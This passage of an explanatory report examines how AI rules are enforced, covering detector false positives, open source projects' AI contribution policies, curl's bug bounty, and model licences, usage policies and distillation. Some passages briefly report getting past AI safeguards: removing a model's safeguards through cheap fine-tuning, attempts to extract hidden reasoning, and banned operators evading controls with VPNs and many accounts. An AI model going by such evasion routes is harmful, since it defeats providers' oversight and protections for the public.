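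The choice of detector matters because false-positive rates vary widely. *Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) tested 13 publicly available detectors on academic manuscripts that non-native speakers wrote before ChatGPT was released. Six detectors flagged more than 85 percent of the manuscripts, while four flagged fewer than 1 percent. Professional human editing raised some detectors' false-positive rates and lowered others'. One author works for the editing company that supplied the manuscripts. The test also left out Pangram and GPTZero, so it provides little evidence about the best commercial products. But the results are a strong reason not to use whatever free tool is available. A rule maker should test its chosen detector on older texts by its own members, including non-native writers, before relying on it.

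### Appeals

An AI detector usually returns only a label and a score, which gives an accused author little evidence to challenge, whereas plagiarism software can show the passage they appear to have copied. Johnston (2026), in *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?*, reports that writers who say editors falsely accused them are left wondering what triggered the result.

An appeal can provide evidence that the finished text does not. Schnell contrasts detectors with Alan Turing's imitation game, in which an interrogator can keep questioning a hidden respondent to identify them. An editor hearing an appeal can likewise ask for drafts or ask the author to explain a choice. Volunteers have little time for this, but the right to appeal should at least cover sanctions that would be hard to undo.

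Appeals may also increase compliance. Tyler argues that people obey an authority more readily when they think its procedures are fair, which depends partly on whether it lets them state their case and explains its decision. He considers perceived fairness a stronger influence than deterrence. Much of the evidence concerns police and courts, and a large part of it is Tyler's own work, so the size of the effect on a journal or a platform is uncertain. A more modest reason, based on the formula, is that overturning wrong accusations widens the gap between a rule-breaker's risk and an innocent person's.

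### Measuring the effect

The admissions rule may have had an effect even though 56 percent of applicants broke it. Without the rule, the figure might have been 80 percent, or it might have been the same. To find out, a researcher needs to estimate what applicants would have done if the rule had not existed.

The usual method is to compare adopters of a rule with non-adopters, before and after adoption. Suppose the share of papers written mainly by AI rises from 4 to 12 percent at journals that ban them, and from 5 to 18 percent at journals that do not. The share rose by 8 percentage points at the adopters and 13 at the others, so the estimated effect of the ban is a reduction of 5 points. Looking only at the adopters would suggest that the ban failed, because their share tripled. Comparing the two groups only after the ban would give a reduction of 6 points, but the adopters' share was already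 1 point lower before it.

The method assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the rule. Researchers can check whether the groups changed similarly in earlier years. Nagin describes a good example, Steven Raphael and Jens Ludwig's study of Project Exile, which brought longer federal prison sentences for gun crimes to Richmond, Virginia. They compared Richmond with cities whose gun homicide rates had followed similar trends beforehand, and compared adult with juvenile homicide arrests within the city. They found no apparent deterrent effect. An experiment is better where a rule maker can run one. A platform could introduce a rule in a random half of its communities and extend it to the rest later.

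### Common mistakes

Groups that adopt a rule usually differ from those that don't. An open source project is more likely to ban AI-generated code if it already receives a lot of it, so a simple comparison could make bans appear to attract it. Early research on how prisons affect crime had the same problem, because crime rates also affect punishment. Comparing changes over time between adopters and non-adopters removes differences that stay constant, but if a temporary surge prompted the rule, the end of that surge can still be mistaken for the rule's effect.

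Adoption dates are often missing, so researchers cannot separate papers written before a rule from papers written under it. He and Bu (2025) acknowledge this gap in *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, their study of 5,114 journals. Projects and companies can prevent it by keeping dated versions of their rules.

Breaches can also move elsewhere. If two projects each receive 100 AI-generated pull requests a month and one bans them, 40 might move to the other. Comparing the projects would then show 60 against 140, an apparent reduction of 80, although the total is still 200. Researchers should therefore count breaches in the places where people are likely to go. Crime may move less than expected, since researchers found no material shift to neighbouring areas in nine evaluations of concentrated policing that Nagin discusses, but changing project online is much easier than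 changing neighbourhood.

Another mistake is to count written policies or sanctions instead of measuring conduct. The number of journals with an AI policy doesn't show whether anyone follows those policies. A low number of sanctions can mean that everyone complies or that nobody is checking, and a rise can mean more breaches or better detection. Nagin makes a similar point about arrest figures, which leave out the crimes that people decided not to attempt.

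Detectors are more useful for measuring a group than for accusing individuals, because a researcher can correct the group's flagged share for known error rates. With the detector in the table, the share of people who broke the rule is the flagged share minus 2 percentage points, divided by 0.88, so if 10 percent are flagged, about 9 percent broke the rule. This correction fails if the rule leads people to disguise their AI use, because the flagged share then falls while conduct stays the same. A rule maker should therefore also measure the harm it wants to prevent, such as hours spent on review or defects found later.

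## Writing and enforcing AI rules in open source projects

An open source project has to decide whether outsiders may submit AI-generated code, whether they must disclose it, and who is responsible for it. *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli, 2026) found AI rules for contributors in 245 of the 2,000 most popular active projects on GitHub, about one in eight. The true share may be higher, because the study searched only files stored with the code and some projects publish their rules elsewhere.

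They added rules from 36 well-known projects and organisations and classified all 281 policies by hand. Two of them separately classified the same 30 policies and agreed 90 percent of the time. Of the 281 policies, 83.3 percent permit or encourage AI in code contributions, 14.9 percent forbid it, and the rest do not cover code. An earlier study, *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (Hora and Robbes, 2026), found that 78 percent of 118 policies allowed AI. The difference is weak evidence of growing tolerance, because the earlier study grouped projects that discourage AI with those that ban it.

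Maintainers are still changing these rules. Hora and colleagues also tracked 92 files devoted solely to AI policy, 84 of which dated from 2026. Maintainers had already revised half of them. Few revisions came with an explanation, but those that did were most often meant to tighten quality checks or clarify disclosure.

### Forbidding AI code

The Linux distribution Gentoo adopted an early ban on 14 April 2024, when its council voted to forbid any contribution made with the help of AI language tools. According to Gentoo's *AI policy* (2024), the council was concerned that unsettled copyright law could expose the project to claims and weaken its own licences, and that plausible but wrong code takes up reviewers' time. The council also objected to how AI companies obtain training data, use energy and affect workers. Gentoo can still distribute AI software that others have written.

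During the debate, the developer Sam James worried that the ban was slightly performative because nobody could really enforce it. Górny (2024), who had proposed the ban in the message thread *RFC*, agreed there that reliable detection was not feasible. He added that he did not want Gentoo to pursue everything that looked AI-generated. The aim was to say that the project did not want such contributions and to ask people not to send them.

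A request like that can influence people who care what the project wants. It does little to reduce copyright risk, because anyone who ignores the ban has good reason to hide that they did. If a court later ruled that a model's output infringed someone's rights, Gentoo would have no record of which code to remove. The ban is more useful for saving review time, since a maintainer can reject an obvious case without debating its merits.

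NetBSD, another operating system, took a different approach in May 2024. Its commit guidelines already told developers not to add "tainted" code, meaning code whose origin or licence might not permit its use. The project now presumes that AI-generated code is tainted, and developers need written approval from the core team before adding it. This puts the burden of proof on the developer. It also fits the project's existing practice of asking the authors of other people's code whether they copied any of it, since a language model cannot answer that question reliably.

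NetBSD's rule is more likely to work than a ban aimed at the public, because it binds developers who already have permission to change the code. They have a position to lose, and new ones have a sponsor in the project. But the core team still depends on them to admit that they used a model.

### Requiring disclosure

Among the 281 policies, 48.8 percent require contributors to disclose AI use, 4.6 percent expressly do not require it, and the rest leave the question open. Disclosure rules also conflict between projects. RustPython, a version of the Python language written in Rust, requires an "Assisted-by" line in the commit message and forbids the "Co-authored-by" line that many coding agents add by default. Apache Kafka, a data streaming system, accepts "Co-authored-by". The maintainers of Requests, a Python library, tell contributors to delete any such credit to an AI model. Someone who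 works on all three can easily break a rule by accident.

Many policies apply only to "significant" or "substantial" AI use and leave contributors to guess what that means. The Godot game engine has a more workable threshold, since its maintainers presume that a change of 15 lines or fewer is trivial. Kornia, a computer vision library, asks contributors to classify their work as human-written, AI-assisted or AI-generated, and promises not to punish anyone for misjudging the category. That promise makes it safer to be honest, and other projects could easily copy it.

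The Linux kernel's "Assisted-by" tag, which discloses the use of AI, originally named the model. In *coding-assistants*, a July discussion on the kernel's mailing list, Corbet (2026) recalled that this was meant to let developers trace the affected code if a court ruled against a particular model, or if a model turned out to favour a particular kind of security flaw. He could not guess whether either use would ever matter. In the same discussion, Brauner (2026) proposed replacing the model's name with "LLM", for large language model, to end the free advertising for AI companies. The kernel's documentation had adopted that wording by August.

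Corbet also counted 706 commits with the tag in the first test release of kernel 7.2, about 5 percent of the total. Nobody knows how many should have had it. If contributors had used AI for a quarter of all commits, only about one in five of those commits would have complied with the rule. Corbet thought the project should either enforce the rule seriously or drop it.

In *Documentation*, Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer who posts as Greg KH (2026), wanted to keep the tag because it helped him decide how to review a patch. Laurent Pinchart used it to decide how much priority to give a patch. These are reasonable uses of disclosure, but they give contributors a reason to stay silent, since disclosing AI use risks a slower or more sceptical review that they could otherwise avoid unless a maintainer became suspicious. Shortening the tag to "LLM" did not remove that incentive.

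### Who answers for the code

The kernel's main safeguard, the Developer Certificate of Origin, is older than AI coding tools. The project adopted it in 2004, after the software company SCO claimed that Linux contained its code. By adding a "Signed-off-by" line, contributors certify that they wrote the code or otherwise have the right to submit it under the project's licence. Many other projects use the same certificate.

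The certificate fits AI-generated code imperfectly because models sometimes repeat parts of their training data almost word for word, and a contributor who does not recognise the passage cannot know who owns it. Signing therefore identifies a person who has accepted responsibility for the code, but does not prove that the code is free of copied material. Maintainers can quickly check for the sign-off line.

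Hora and colleagues found that 67.3 percent of policies require a high level of human involvement, such as contributors reviewing, testing and being able to explain their code, but only 43.4 percent expressly make the contributor responsible for the code. The maintainers of Ghostty, a terminal program, tell people not to contribute if they cannot explain their changes without AI tools. A maintainer can test this by asking the contributor a question, whether or not the contributor has disclosed using AI.

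A contributor can also have a model write the answer. This may be partly why 27.8 percent of the policies ban AI from comments and discussions, about twice the share that permit it. These bans are as hard to enforce as bans on AI code, and asking for evidence is more reliable. The kernel's instructions for finding bugs with AI tell the assistant to try to reproduce any nontrivial bug, then write a fix and test it. A person must review the result and send it.

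### What foundations decide and what projects decide

Foundations mostly deal with legal questions that all their projects share, while individual projects deal with quality and workload. The Linux Foundation's *Guidance Regarding Use of Generative AI Tools for Open Source Software Development* allows AI-generated code in principle. Under the guidance, contributors should check that the tool's terms do not conflict with the project's licence and that any third-party material in the output is used with permission. Projects may adopt their own rules, and contributors should also follow their employers' policies.

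The Linux kernel, which the foundation supports, added human sign-off and the tag. The rule is stricter for drivers/staging, an area of simple clean-up work where newcomers learn to contribute. In August 2026 Kroah-Hartman announced that he would reject AI-generated patches there. It's FOSS's *While Torvalds Makes Peace With AI in Linux* reports that he will still accept a security fix if the submitter has tested it on the relevant hardware. A contributor may therefore follow both the foundation's guidance and the kernel's general rule and still have a patch rejected.

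Projects in the Apache Software Foundation differ in a similar way. The foundation recommends labeling AI-generated code, and Kafka instructs its contributors to do so. Flink's maintainers warn that they will close without review any pull requests that look AI-generated and unrefined. A foundation would struggle to write that rule for all its projects, because the right response depends on how many reviewers each one has.

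### What maintainers do with suspected AI slop

Closing pull requests is the most common threat against low-quality AI work, but only 91 of the 281 policies mention it. Banning users is mentioned in 39, and some policies contain both threats. To see what happens in practice, Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, searched 10,000 popular, mature GitHub projects for pull requests with titles or labels containing terms such as "slop" or "AI spam". After removing false matches by hand, they had 1,786 pull requests from 76 projects, opened between July 2024 and July 2026.

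Of these, 97.9 percent were closed without being merged, half of them within about six and a half hours. Maintainers made 90 percent of the closures, bots 5.9 percent and the authors 4.1 percent. Only 13.9 percent of the authors disclosed AI use at the start, and another 1.6 percent did so after a maintainer asked. People flagged almost all of the submissions, and bots flagged or closed 119. The paper's tally shows that 439, about a quarter, received no explanation, although its summary states that most received none. In another 117 cases, the maintainer's only reason was that the work looked AI-generated. Maintainers cited a breach of the project's AI policy in only 141 cases. Many of the other reasons, such as duplicated work, incorrect fixes and failed builds, would have justified rejection before AI tools existed.

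Two projects supplied about 42 percent of the sample. The sample is also a minimum, because many maintainers may close such pull requests without using the word "slop". Most importantly, it contains only work that maintainers noticed and disliked, so it would miss undisclosed AI-generated code that they accepted. The 97.9 percent is therefore not a detection rate. The 13.9 percent is not a general disclosure rate either, because maintainers are unlikely to apply a slop label to good, openly AI-assisted work or to AI work that nobody recognises.

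### Limiting who can submit

GitHub has given projects ways to reduce the submissions that reach reviewers. Since February 2026, projects have been able to turn off pull requests or accept them only from collaborators, the people with permission to change the code (GitHub, 2026). In June, GitHub extended the collaborator-only option to issues, the bug reports and requests that people file with a project (GitHub, 2026).

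Another June feature caps the number of pull requests that each outsider may have open at once. Maintainers can exempt trusted contributors. They can also apply one cap across all of an organisation's projects, as GitHub's *Set pull request limits at the organization level* explains. Pull requests opened by an AI agent count towards its user's limit.

GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise* argues that a cap on pull requests makes contributors choose which work they most want reviewed. GitHub built the feature and chose the maintainers quoted in its favor, including one from AutoGPT, an AI agent project, who said it made people want to review pull requests again. The cap is well suited to the problem at Homebrew, a package manager, where enthusiastic users sent many pull requests that all needed nearly identical review.

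The cap would have stopped few of the flagged pull requests in Raskin and colleagues' sample. Most authors opened only one, and quick closure would have freed their slot the same day. The cap applies within one project or organisation, so it also misses people who send pull requests to hundreds of unrelated projects. GitHub acknowledges this gap and says it is exploring it. The cap is most useful against the rare account that floods a single project.

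Raskin and colleagues report that Codeberg, a non-profit host of open source code, changed its terms of service to ban contributions generated by language models. GitHub's tools let each project decide, whereas a ban in a host's terms also covers projects that would welcome AI, which would have to move to another host. A host that can remove accounts or projects has a stronger sanction than a maintainer who can only close a pull request, but it has the same difficulty recognising AI-generated code.

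### The end of curl's bug bounty

Low-quality submissions can take up a lot of review time, as they did at curl. In April 2019, the project began paying people who reported security flaws through the platform HackerOne. Before it stopped paying in January 2026, the share of reports that identified real vulnerabilities fell from over 15 percent to under 5 percent, according to Daniel Stenberg's *The end of the curl bug-bounty*.

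His figures, including those from an April post, *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), give the number of reports that the team had to read for each real vulnerability:

| Period | Reports confirmed as vulnerabilities | Reports read per vulnerability |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2024 | 73 of 477 (15.3%) | 6.5 |
| 2025 | below 5% | more than 20 |
| Spring 2026, without payments | 15 to 16% | 6 to 7 |

Another 92 of the 477 early reports described real bugs that were not security flaws, so the team read about three reports for every real bug, security flaw or not. Stenberg estimated in 2025 that each report took three or four people perhaps half an hour each, and sometimes much longer. At the low end of that estimate, 1.5 hours per report, the team spent about 10 hours reading reports for each real vulnerability before the decline and more than 30 hours in 2025.

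Curl's sanctions had not prevented this. HackerOne lowers a user's reputation after a bad report, but Stenberg pointed out that a new user could open another account the following week. He also considered charging a fee to submit a report, but rejected the idea because international payments are a burden to administer and the fee would keep out some people with genuine findings.

Stenberg doesn't attribute the recovery to ending the payments, although the table seems to show that ending them worked. When someone asked on social media what curl had changed, he replied from his account, bagder, "we changed nothing, the tooling changed". Maintainers of more than 20 other projects told him they were seeing the same rise in good AI-assisted reports. Money cannot fully explain the earlier decline either, because other open source projects that paid for reports, such as Ruby and Rails, saw no comparable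 surge.

The recovery did not reduce the workload. Stenberg wrote that by May the team was receiving more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate. At 1.5 hours each, that is over ten hours a week, on a team where some members may have only three hours a week for curl. The project therefore closed its reporting channels for all of July. In *What the bliss taught us* (2026), Stenberg called this possibly the project's best decision in a long while. The pause gave volunteers a rest, but anyone who found a real flaw in early July had to wait a month to report it.

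### The cost to newcomers

Limits on entry most affect people maintainers do not yet know. Raskin and colleagues cite a study of 294 projects by Afroz and colleagues, which found that merge rates fell in 2025 as submissions rose, and that one-time contributors fared worse relative to others. The fall may partly reflect worse code and partly maintainers' impatience with strangers, but the reported figures do not separate the two.

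Some rules openly disadvantage newcomers. The maintainers of mypy, a tool that checks Python code, close new contributors' pull requests if they are mostly AI-generated. At Hugging Face's Transformers, a library for running AI models, a bot has flagged accounts for being new. GitHub plans to automatically exempt contributors from a cap if they have older accounts or earlier accepted work, which newcomers are less likely to have.

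Limiting pull requests to collaborators shuts out everyone who has not already earned the maintainers' trust. The limit makes sense during a flood of pull requests, especially if outsiders can still propose changes another way. PocketBase, a database tool, let them open an issue or discussion with a link to their proposed fix. A cap on how many pull requests each person can have open does less harm, because a beginner rarely needs more than one.

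AI can also take away the tasks that beginners learn from. Kroah-Hartman gives this reason for the staging rule, and one of the revisions that Hora and colleagues list bars AI from easy issues that come with instructions. Such a rule hardly burdens experienced contributors. Its success depends on whether beginners want to learn, and people who mainly want an accepted patch on their CV may ignore it.

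### Answers to the five questions

1. An AI rule binds anyone who wants a project to accept their code. Leaving is expensive for regular contributors, who would lose their standing, and almost free for someone who sends one patch. Open source licences also let people copy a project and run their own version, which Linus Torvalds, who leads the Linux kernel, told critics of AI to do if they disagreed with him. Few people have the time to maintain one.

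2. Maintainers can easily see a missing signature or a failed test, and GitHub enforces its caps automatically. They often cannot see undisclosed AI use. Kroah-Hartman says that AI-generated patches are very obvious, but he can only know about the ones he has recognised.

3. The usual sanction is closure, and it is nearly certain once a maintainer flags a pull request as slop. It costs the contributor little if a model did the work in minutes. A ban costs more, especially for someone with a long record under one name, but a stranger can open a new account.

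4. Formal appeals are rare. Authors protested in 4.1 percent of Raskin and colleagues' cases. Vitest, a testing tool, has a cheap alternative: maintainers label a suspect pull request "maybe automated" and close it after three days unless a real person responds. A quick reply is enough for closure, since the author can resubmit. Ghostty's public list of people who submit slop calls for a proper appeal, because other projects may use it to exclude them too.

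5. There is little evidence that the rules have changed how people use AI. The kernel's 5 percent shows that some contributors complied, but not how many ignored the rule. Maintainers flagged 342 pull requests opened in May 2026, 327 in June and 335 in July, so GitHub's cap, introduced in mid-June, brought no visible fall. That is a weak test, because it does not show how many of the affected projects turned the cap on. GitHub could find out by comparing adopters with non-adopters, including how many of their newcomers return.

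## Attaching conditions to AI models through licences and usage policies

A company's power to control how other people use its AI model depends mainly on how it releases the model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep their leading models on their own servers, and a usage policy binds the customers who reach them through an app or a programming interface. Other companies publish a model's weights for anyone to download and attach a licence, but they can't see what people then do with the weights or switch off the copies.

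Most publishers of open weights choose an ordinary open source licence such as Apache 2.0 or MIT. These permissive licences allow any use, as long as anyone who passes the model on keeps the licence text and copyright notice. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) reports that 61.4 percent of the top 500 open-weight models have permissive licences.

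Responsible AI Licenses, or RAIL, include a list of forbidden uses. The one released with the image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022 forbids using the model "to provide medical advice and medical results interpretation". Meta wrote its own licence for Llama, its family of open-weight models, and added an acceptable use policy. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) says that restrictions on harmful uses serve the public interest but affect how freely people, especially governments that want legal clarity, can share and adapt a model.

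### What the main providers forbid

Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, a computer scientist and a law professor, compared the terms that model companies published in 2023 and 2024. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all prohibited illegal activity, promoting violence, invading privacy and deceptive impersonation. Their clauses differed more on these subjects:

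| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta (Llama 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | No explicit or suggestive content | No explicit content | No explicit content | No sexual solicitation |
| Professional advice | A qualified person must review tailored advice, and the user must disclose the AI | A qualified professional must review advice in high-risk fields | No unlicensed practice | No unlicensed practice |
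| Elections | No campaigning or lobbying | No campaigns or interference | No clause cited | No clause cited |
| Rival models | No using output to build competing models | No building competing products or models | No building competing models | No using output to improve other language models |

Companies often revise their licences and usage policies. For example, with Llama 3.1 in July 2024, Meta dropped its clause on rival models and instead required developers to put "Llama" at the start of the names of models built on Llama.

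The row on professional advice shows how drafting affects enforcement. OpenAI and Anthropic can't observe whether a doctor checked a model's answer before a patient saw it. Google and Meta largely repeated existing law, which adds little for anyone who already obeys it. Henderson and Lemley found that models did not refuse requests for medical, financial or legal advice, so on this subject the companies relied on their customers' honesty.

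### What happens after a breach

Every request to a hosted model passes through the provider's servers, so the provider can monitor use and enforce its rules. The model may refuse a request, but if it answers, the provider can log the exchange, run software that flags suspicious requests, and have staff review the account's history. The provider can then warn the customer or close the account. In January 2024, OpenAI banned a developer who had used its model to build a chatbot imitating Dean Phillips, a US presidential candidate, for a political group that supported him. That September, it warned users that they could lose access if they tried to make a model reveal its hidden reasoning.

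Enforcement has gaps at each stage. Researchers removed a model's safeguards entirely by spending less than a dollar on OpenAI's own customisation service. Checking logs may mean reading confidential material, and some breaches are hard to recognise because a fraudulent email can be identical to a genuine one.

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, describes a Russian and an Iranian influence campaign whose ChatGPT accounts the company had closed. Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026) reports that the Russian operators ran a fake research centre in Latin America and used ChatGPT to forge “leaked” documents. OpenAI doesn't offer its models in Russia, so they used virtual private networks (VPNs) to hide their location. The Iranian operators used seven invented journalists to place nearly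 100 articles in about a dozen outlets.

OpenAI announced the bans late, about 15 months after the earliest of the Iranian articles, which dates from July 2025, although the operators may not have used ChatGPT from the start. The Russian campaign could probably continue without ChatGPT, because local employees, who apparently did not know whom they worked for, produced much of the centre's research. Operators who had already evaded a ban on their whole country could also open new accounts. *OpenAI banned Russian ChatGPT accounts backing covert influence operation* (Paganini, 2026) had reported a similar closure in August, involving AI-written posts and a fake "sovereignty" index.

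Antoniuk gives no number of closed accounts, and a total would not show how many similar ones OpenAI missed.

A publisher of open weights cannot enforce its licence by closing a user's account, but it can sue or ask the sites that host copies to remove them. In March 2023, Meta asked sites to remove copies of Llama under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a US law that lets copyright owners request the removal of infringing copies. It gave up as the model spread and the people hosting it began to contest the requests.

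California's AI Transparency Act obliges the providers it covers to require by contract that licensees keep a model's ability to mark its output as AI-generated. If a provider learns that a licensee has removed this ability, it must revoke the licence within 96 hours. The provider can send a revocation notice in time, but it has no technical means of making the licensee stop using the model.

### Whether a court would enforce the terms

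A provider doesn't need a court to close an account, because it can usually choose whom to serve. It does need a court to recover money, or to stop someone who already has the weights or the output. Henderson and Lemley knew of no model company that had sought damages or an injunction for breach of a licence or usage policy by late 2024, although people were using open image models to make sexual images of real people without their consent. In August 2024 the San Francisco City Attorney sued the operators of websites that did this.

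#### Copyright in weights and outputs

Open source licences rest on copyright, so someone who copies a program while breaking a condition of its licence may be infringing copyright. A US appeals court accepted this reasoning in *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008).

US copyright covers only what people create, so it generally doesn't protect a model's output. The Copyright Office compares a person who prompts a model to someone instructing a commissioned artist. Henderson and Lemley think copyright probably doesn't protect a model's weights either, because an automated training process sets these billions of numbers without a person choosing each one, and because copyright does not cover purely functional things.

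Henderson and Lemley think copyright in model weights is unlikely. The best counterargument is that compiled software also consists of ones and zeros that hardly anyone can read, yet copying it infringes copyright. Henderson and Lemley reply that compiled code, unlike weights, is a translation of something a programmer wrote. Copyright probably does protect the software that runs a model, but users can easily substitute other software. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient* also considers copyright in weights unlikely, though it cites Henderson and Lemley for this, and it notes that no settled precedent exists. Henderson and Lemley analyse US law, but they point to scholars who have raised similar doubts in Canada and the EU.

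#### Contracts and third parties

A company without copyright has to rely on contract, which binds only the people who agreed to it. US courts usually find that visitors agreed to a website's terms if the site gave reasonable notice of them, and anyone who downloads Llama from Meta's official page has to click to accept the licence. But people regularly re-upload models elsewhere with the terms changed or missing, and someone who downloads one of those copies may not have agreed to any terms. Similarly, OpenAI has no contract with a developer who trains a model on ChatGPT answers that someone else posted online.

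#### Copyright preemption

Even a valid contract may be unenforceable because the US Copyright Act preempts rights under state law, including contract law, that are equivalent to copyright. US federal appeals courts disagree about when this applies to contracts. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), the Seventh Circuit enforced a licence that barred commercial use of a database, reasoning that a simple contract between two parties is not equivalent to copyright. The Second Circuit, which covers New York, took a different view in 2022, when it rejected a claim by Genius, a website where fans transcribe song lyrics, that Google had copied its transcriptions in breach of its terms. Genius did not own the lyrics, and the court held that its claim sought control over copying, which copyright law already governs.

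A district judge in California, William Alsup, went further in 2024. He rejected claims by the social media company X against a business that collected public posts by X's users, reasoning that enforcing X's terms would create a private copyright system that conflicted with the one Congress enacted.

Lawyers do not even agree on which courts take which side. *Putting GenAI on Notice* (2025) lists five circuits where copyright apparently never preempts a contract, and describes contracts as presumptively safe from preemption in the Ninth Circuit. Henderson and Lemley think the Ninth Circuit may be closer to the Second. The Ninth Circuit's position matters a great deal because it covers California, where many AI companies have their headquarters.

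The content of a clause also affects how likely a court is to enforce it. A clause against training a rival model restricts the reuse of text that the provider doesn't own, as Genius's terms did. A court has more reason to enforce a clause against impersonating real people, because it protects their privacy and reputation, which are outside copyright's purpose. Henderson and Lemley would welcome enforcement of some narrow responsible-use clauses, but they expect companies to put more effort into protecting themselves from competition.

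#### Court rulings since 2024

Two later rulings point in different directions, and neither concerns a model's own terms. In December 2025, a New York court held that copyright law preempted the publisher Ziff Davis's unjust enrichment claim against OpenAI (Sookman 2025). That claim did not depend on a contract.

*Reddit v. Anthropic* is more relevant. In March 2026 a federal court in California held that copyright law did not preempt Reddit's claims over the use of its content, including breach of contract, and sent the case back to state court. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring (2026), the court relied largely on Reddit's user agreement and its technical safeguards. The ruling did not settle whether Anthropic broke the agreement. But it makes Henderson and Lemley's prediction less certain, because Reddit, like X, mostly hosts text that its users wrote.

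The ruling went against Anthropic, but Anthropic could use the same reasoning against a customer who trained a rival model on the output of its model Claude. Henderson and Lemley anticipated this awkward position. AI companies collect large amounts of other people's data, sometimes against a website's terms, so they may prefer not to win a case that would make everyone's terms easier to enforce.

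Other laws offer providers little help. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people with lawful access to a computer do not break the main federal hacking law merely by misusing that access. The Copyright Office also takes the view that bypassing a model's safeguards does not count as breaking a copyright lock.

A drafter who wants a court to enforce a clause should therefore describe a specific harmful use, avoid restricting copying as such, and make users click to accept the terms. Henderson and Lemley would prefer legislatures to decide which uses of AI to prohibit, and advise companies to rely more on technical measures than on contracts.

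### Whether licence terms survive reuse

A licence can influence only people who know about it. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, traced licences from models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, into applications on GitHub. They collected data on 1.6 million models up to April 2025, selected 9,112 with more than 20 "likes", and searched GitHub for Python files that mentioned them. By analysing the code, they confirmed that 136,375 repositories loaded one of these models. They then used a scanning tool to identify the licences in each repository.

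The researchers call the loss of conditions along this chain licence drift. Where a model had a machine-learning licence, a type that often restricts use, only 0.4 percent of the links led to a repository with a licence of the same type. The figure was 6.7 percent for non-commercial licences and 25.3 percent for copyleft licences such as the GPL, which are long familiar to software developers. Under the researchers' own rules, 35.5 percent of 362,424 links between a model and an application broke the model's licence.

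That result depends heavily on how one reads the licences. The compatibility rules behind the European Commission's licensing tool flag only 3.2 percent of links. The researchers found that machine learning licences commonly require an application to include the model's terms, even if its own code has another licence. Applications that used such a model under a permissive licence account for 109,214 of the 128,568 breaches. Without them, the rate would be about 5 percent.

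The study also detected code that loads a model without distributing it. A developer might publish a short script under the MIT licence that fetches Llama from Meta's official page, where the user still has to accept Meta's terms. Whether the script breaks the licence is debatable. The 35.5 percent figure is therefore better evidence that licence terms get left out than that a court would find a breach.

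Most of the losses seem avoidable. The researchers built a prototype tool that could suggest a compatible licence for 86.4 percent of the conflicts between models and applications. The rest came from choices that a new licence could not fix, such as building on a model with a non-commercial licence.

Developers often fail to meet even the light conditions of permissive licences. Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, examined 4,077 models with permissive labels and found that 95.8 percent lacked the full licence text. Where a model had both the text and a copyright notice, only 5.75 percent of applications kept the notice. By contrast, 74.2 percent of the applications included both the text and a notice for their own licences.

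The audit warns that a missing licence text may leave users with no permission, because ordinary copyright would then apply. If Henderson and Lemley are right that copyright does not protect weights, this problem does not extend to the weights, although it could still affect any code that comes with them.

Neither audit measured what people did with the models. A developer who drops a clause against medical advice may never have built anything medical, and someone who keeps the clause may ignore it.

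### Distillation

In distillation, a developer sends many prompts to a strong model, records its answers, and trains a weaker model to answer in the same way. The weaker model can then come close to the stronger one on particular tasks at a much lower cost. In 2023, researchers at Stanford University used this method to build a small model called Alpaca, starting from Llama's weights and training on answers from an OpenAI model.

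The main providers' terms forbade using their models' output to build competitors, but developers, including the GPT4All project, published many datasets of it. In September 2026, US security agencies accused Chinese AI companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. If the accusation is even partly right, the terms did not deter the companies that providers most wanted to stop.

One reason is that each request looks ordinary. A provider has to recognise a pattern across many requests, and the developer can spread them over many accounts. Suppose a developer wants a million answers and the provider closes each account after 10,000. The developer then needs 100 accounts. At $50 per account, enforcement adds $5,000 to its costs, which is little for a company that would otherwise have to develop the same abilities itself. Closing each account after 100 answers would raise the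 added cost to $500,000.

Suing is not much more promising. Courts are more likely to reject clauses against competition than any others, the developer may have obtained the answers from somebody else, and a US judgment may be hard to enforce against a foreign company.

Commentators also disagree about whether the law should help providers enforce these clauses. The argument for doing so is that providers spend enormous sums on training, and a rival can copy much of the benefit cheaply. Henderson and Lemley answer that these companies trained their own models on other people's work and call that fair use, so they have a weak claim to stop others learning from their output. They also worry that enforcing the clauses would concentrate power in a few companies. On the evidence so far, technical measures such as limits on volume, identity checks and hiding a model's reasoning are more useful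 to a provider than the wording of the clause.

### Answers to the five questions

1. A usage policy binds the provider's customers, and a licence binds, at most, the people who accepted it. Exit is costly for a business that has built its product around one model. It is cheap for someone with a forbidden purpose, who can download an open-weight model and ignore the licence. A powerful customer may also contest the terms, as in the US Department of Defense's dispute with Anthropic.

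2. A hosted provider can see prompts and answers, but often cannot tell what they are for. The publisher of open weights normally learns of a breach only if the results become public.

3. The usual sanction on a hosted model is a closed account, which hurts an established business far more than an influence operation with a supply of new accounts. For open weights, sanctions have been rare, and the one clear attempt, Meta's takedown requests, failed.

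4. A customer who loses an account depends largely on the provider's willingness to reconsider, since the provider is usually free to refuse service. People who hosted Llama were in a stronger position because they could contest Meta's requests. Public criticism can also work. The image company Midjourney once threatened in its terms to pursue users who knowingly infringed copyright, at a time when researchers were testing whether its models did so. It withdrew the threat after they complained that it discouraged their work.

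5. Nobody has shown how much these terms change conduct. The licence audits measure paperwork, and the bans show only that some users broke the rules and that OpenAI caught them. Meta's decision to lift its ban on training other models with Llama's output offers a possible test. Researchers could count how many developers reported such training before and after July 2024, and compare the change with the trend for a provider that kept its ban. Developers may have hidden forbidden training, however, so part of any rise could reflect greater openness.

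## Enforcing AI rules through platforms, payment networks and websites

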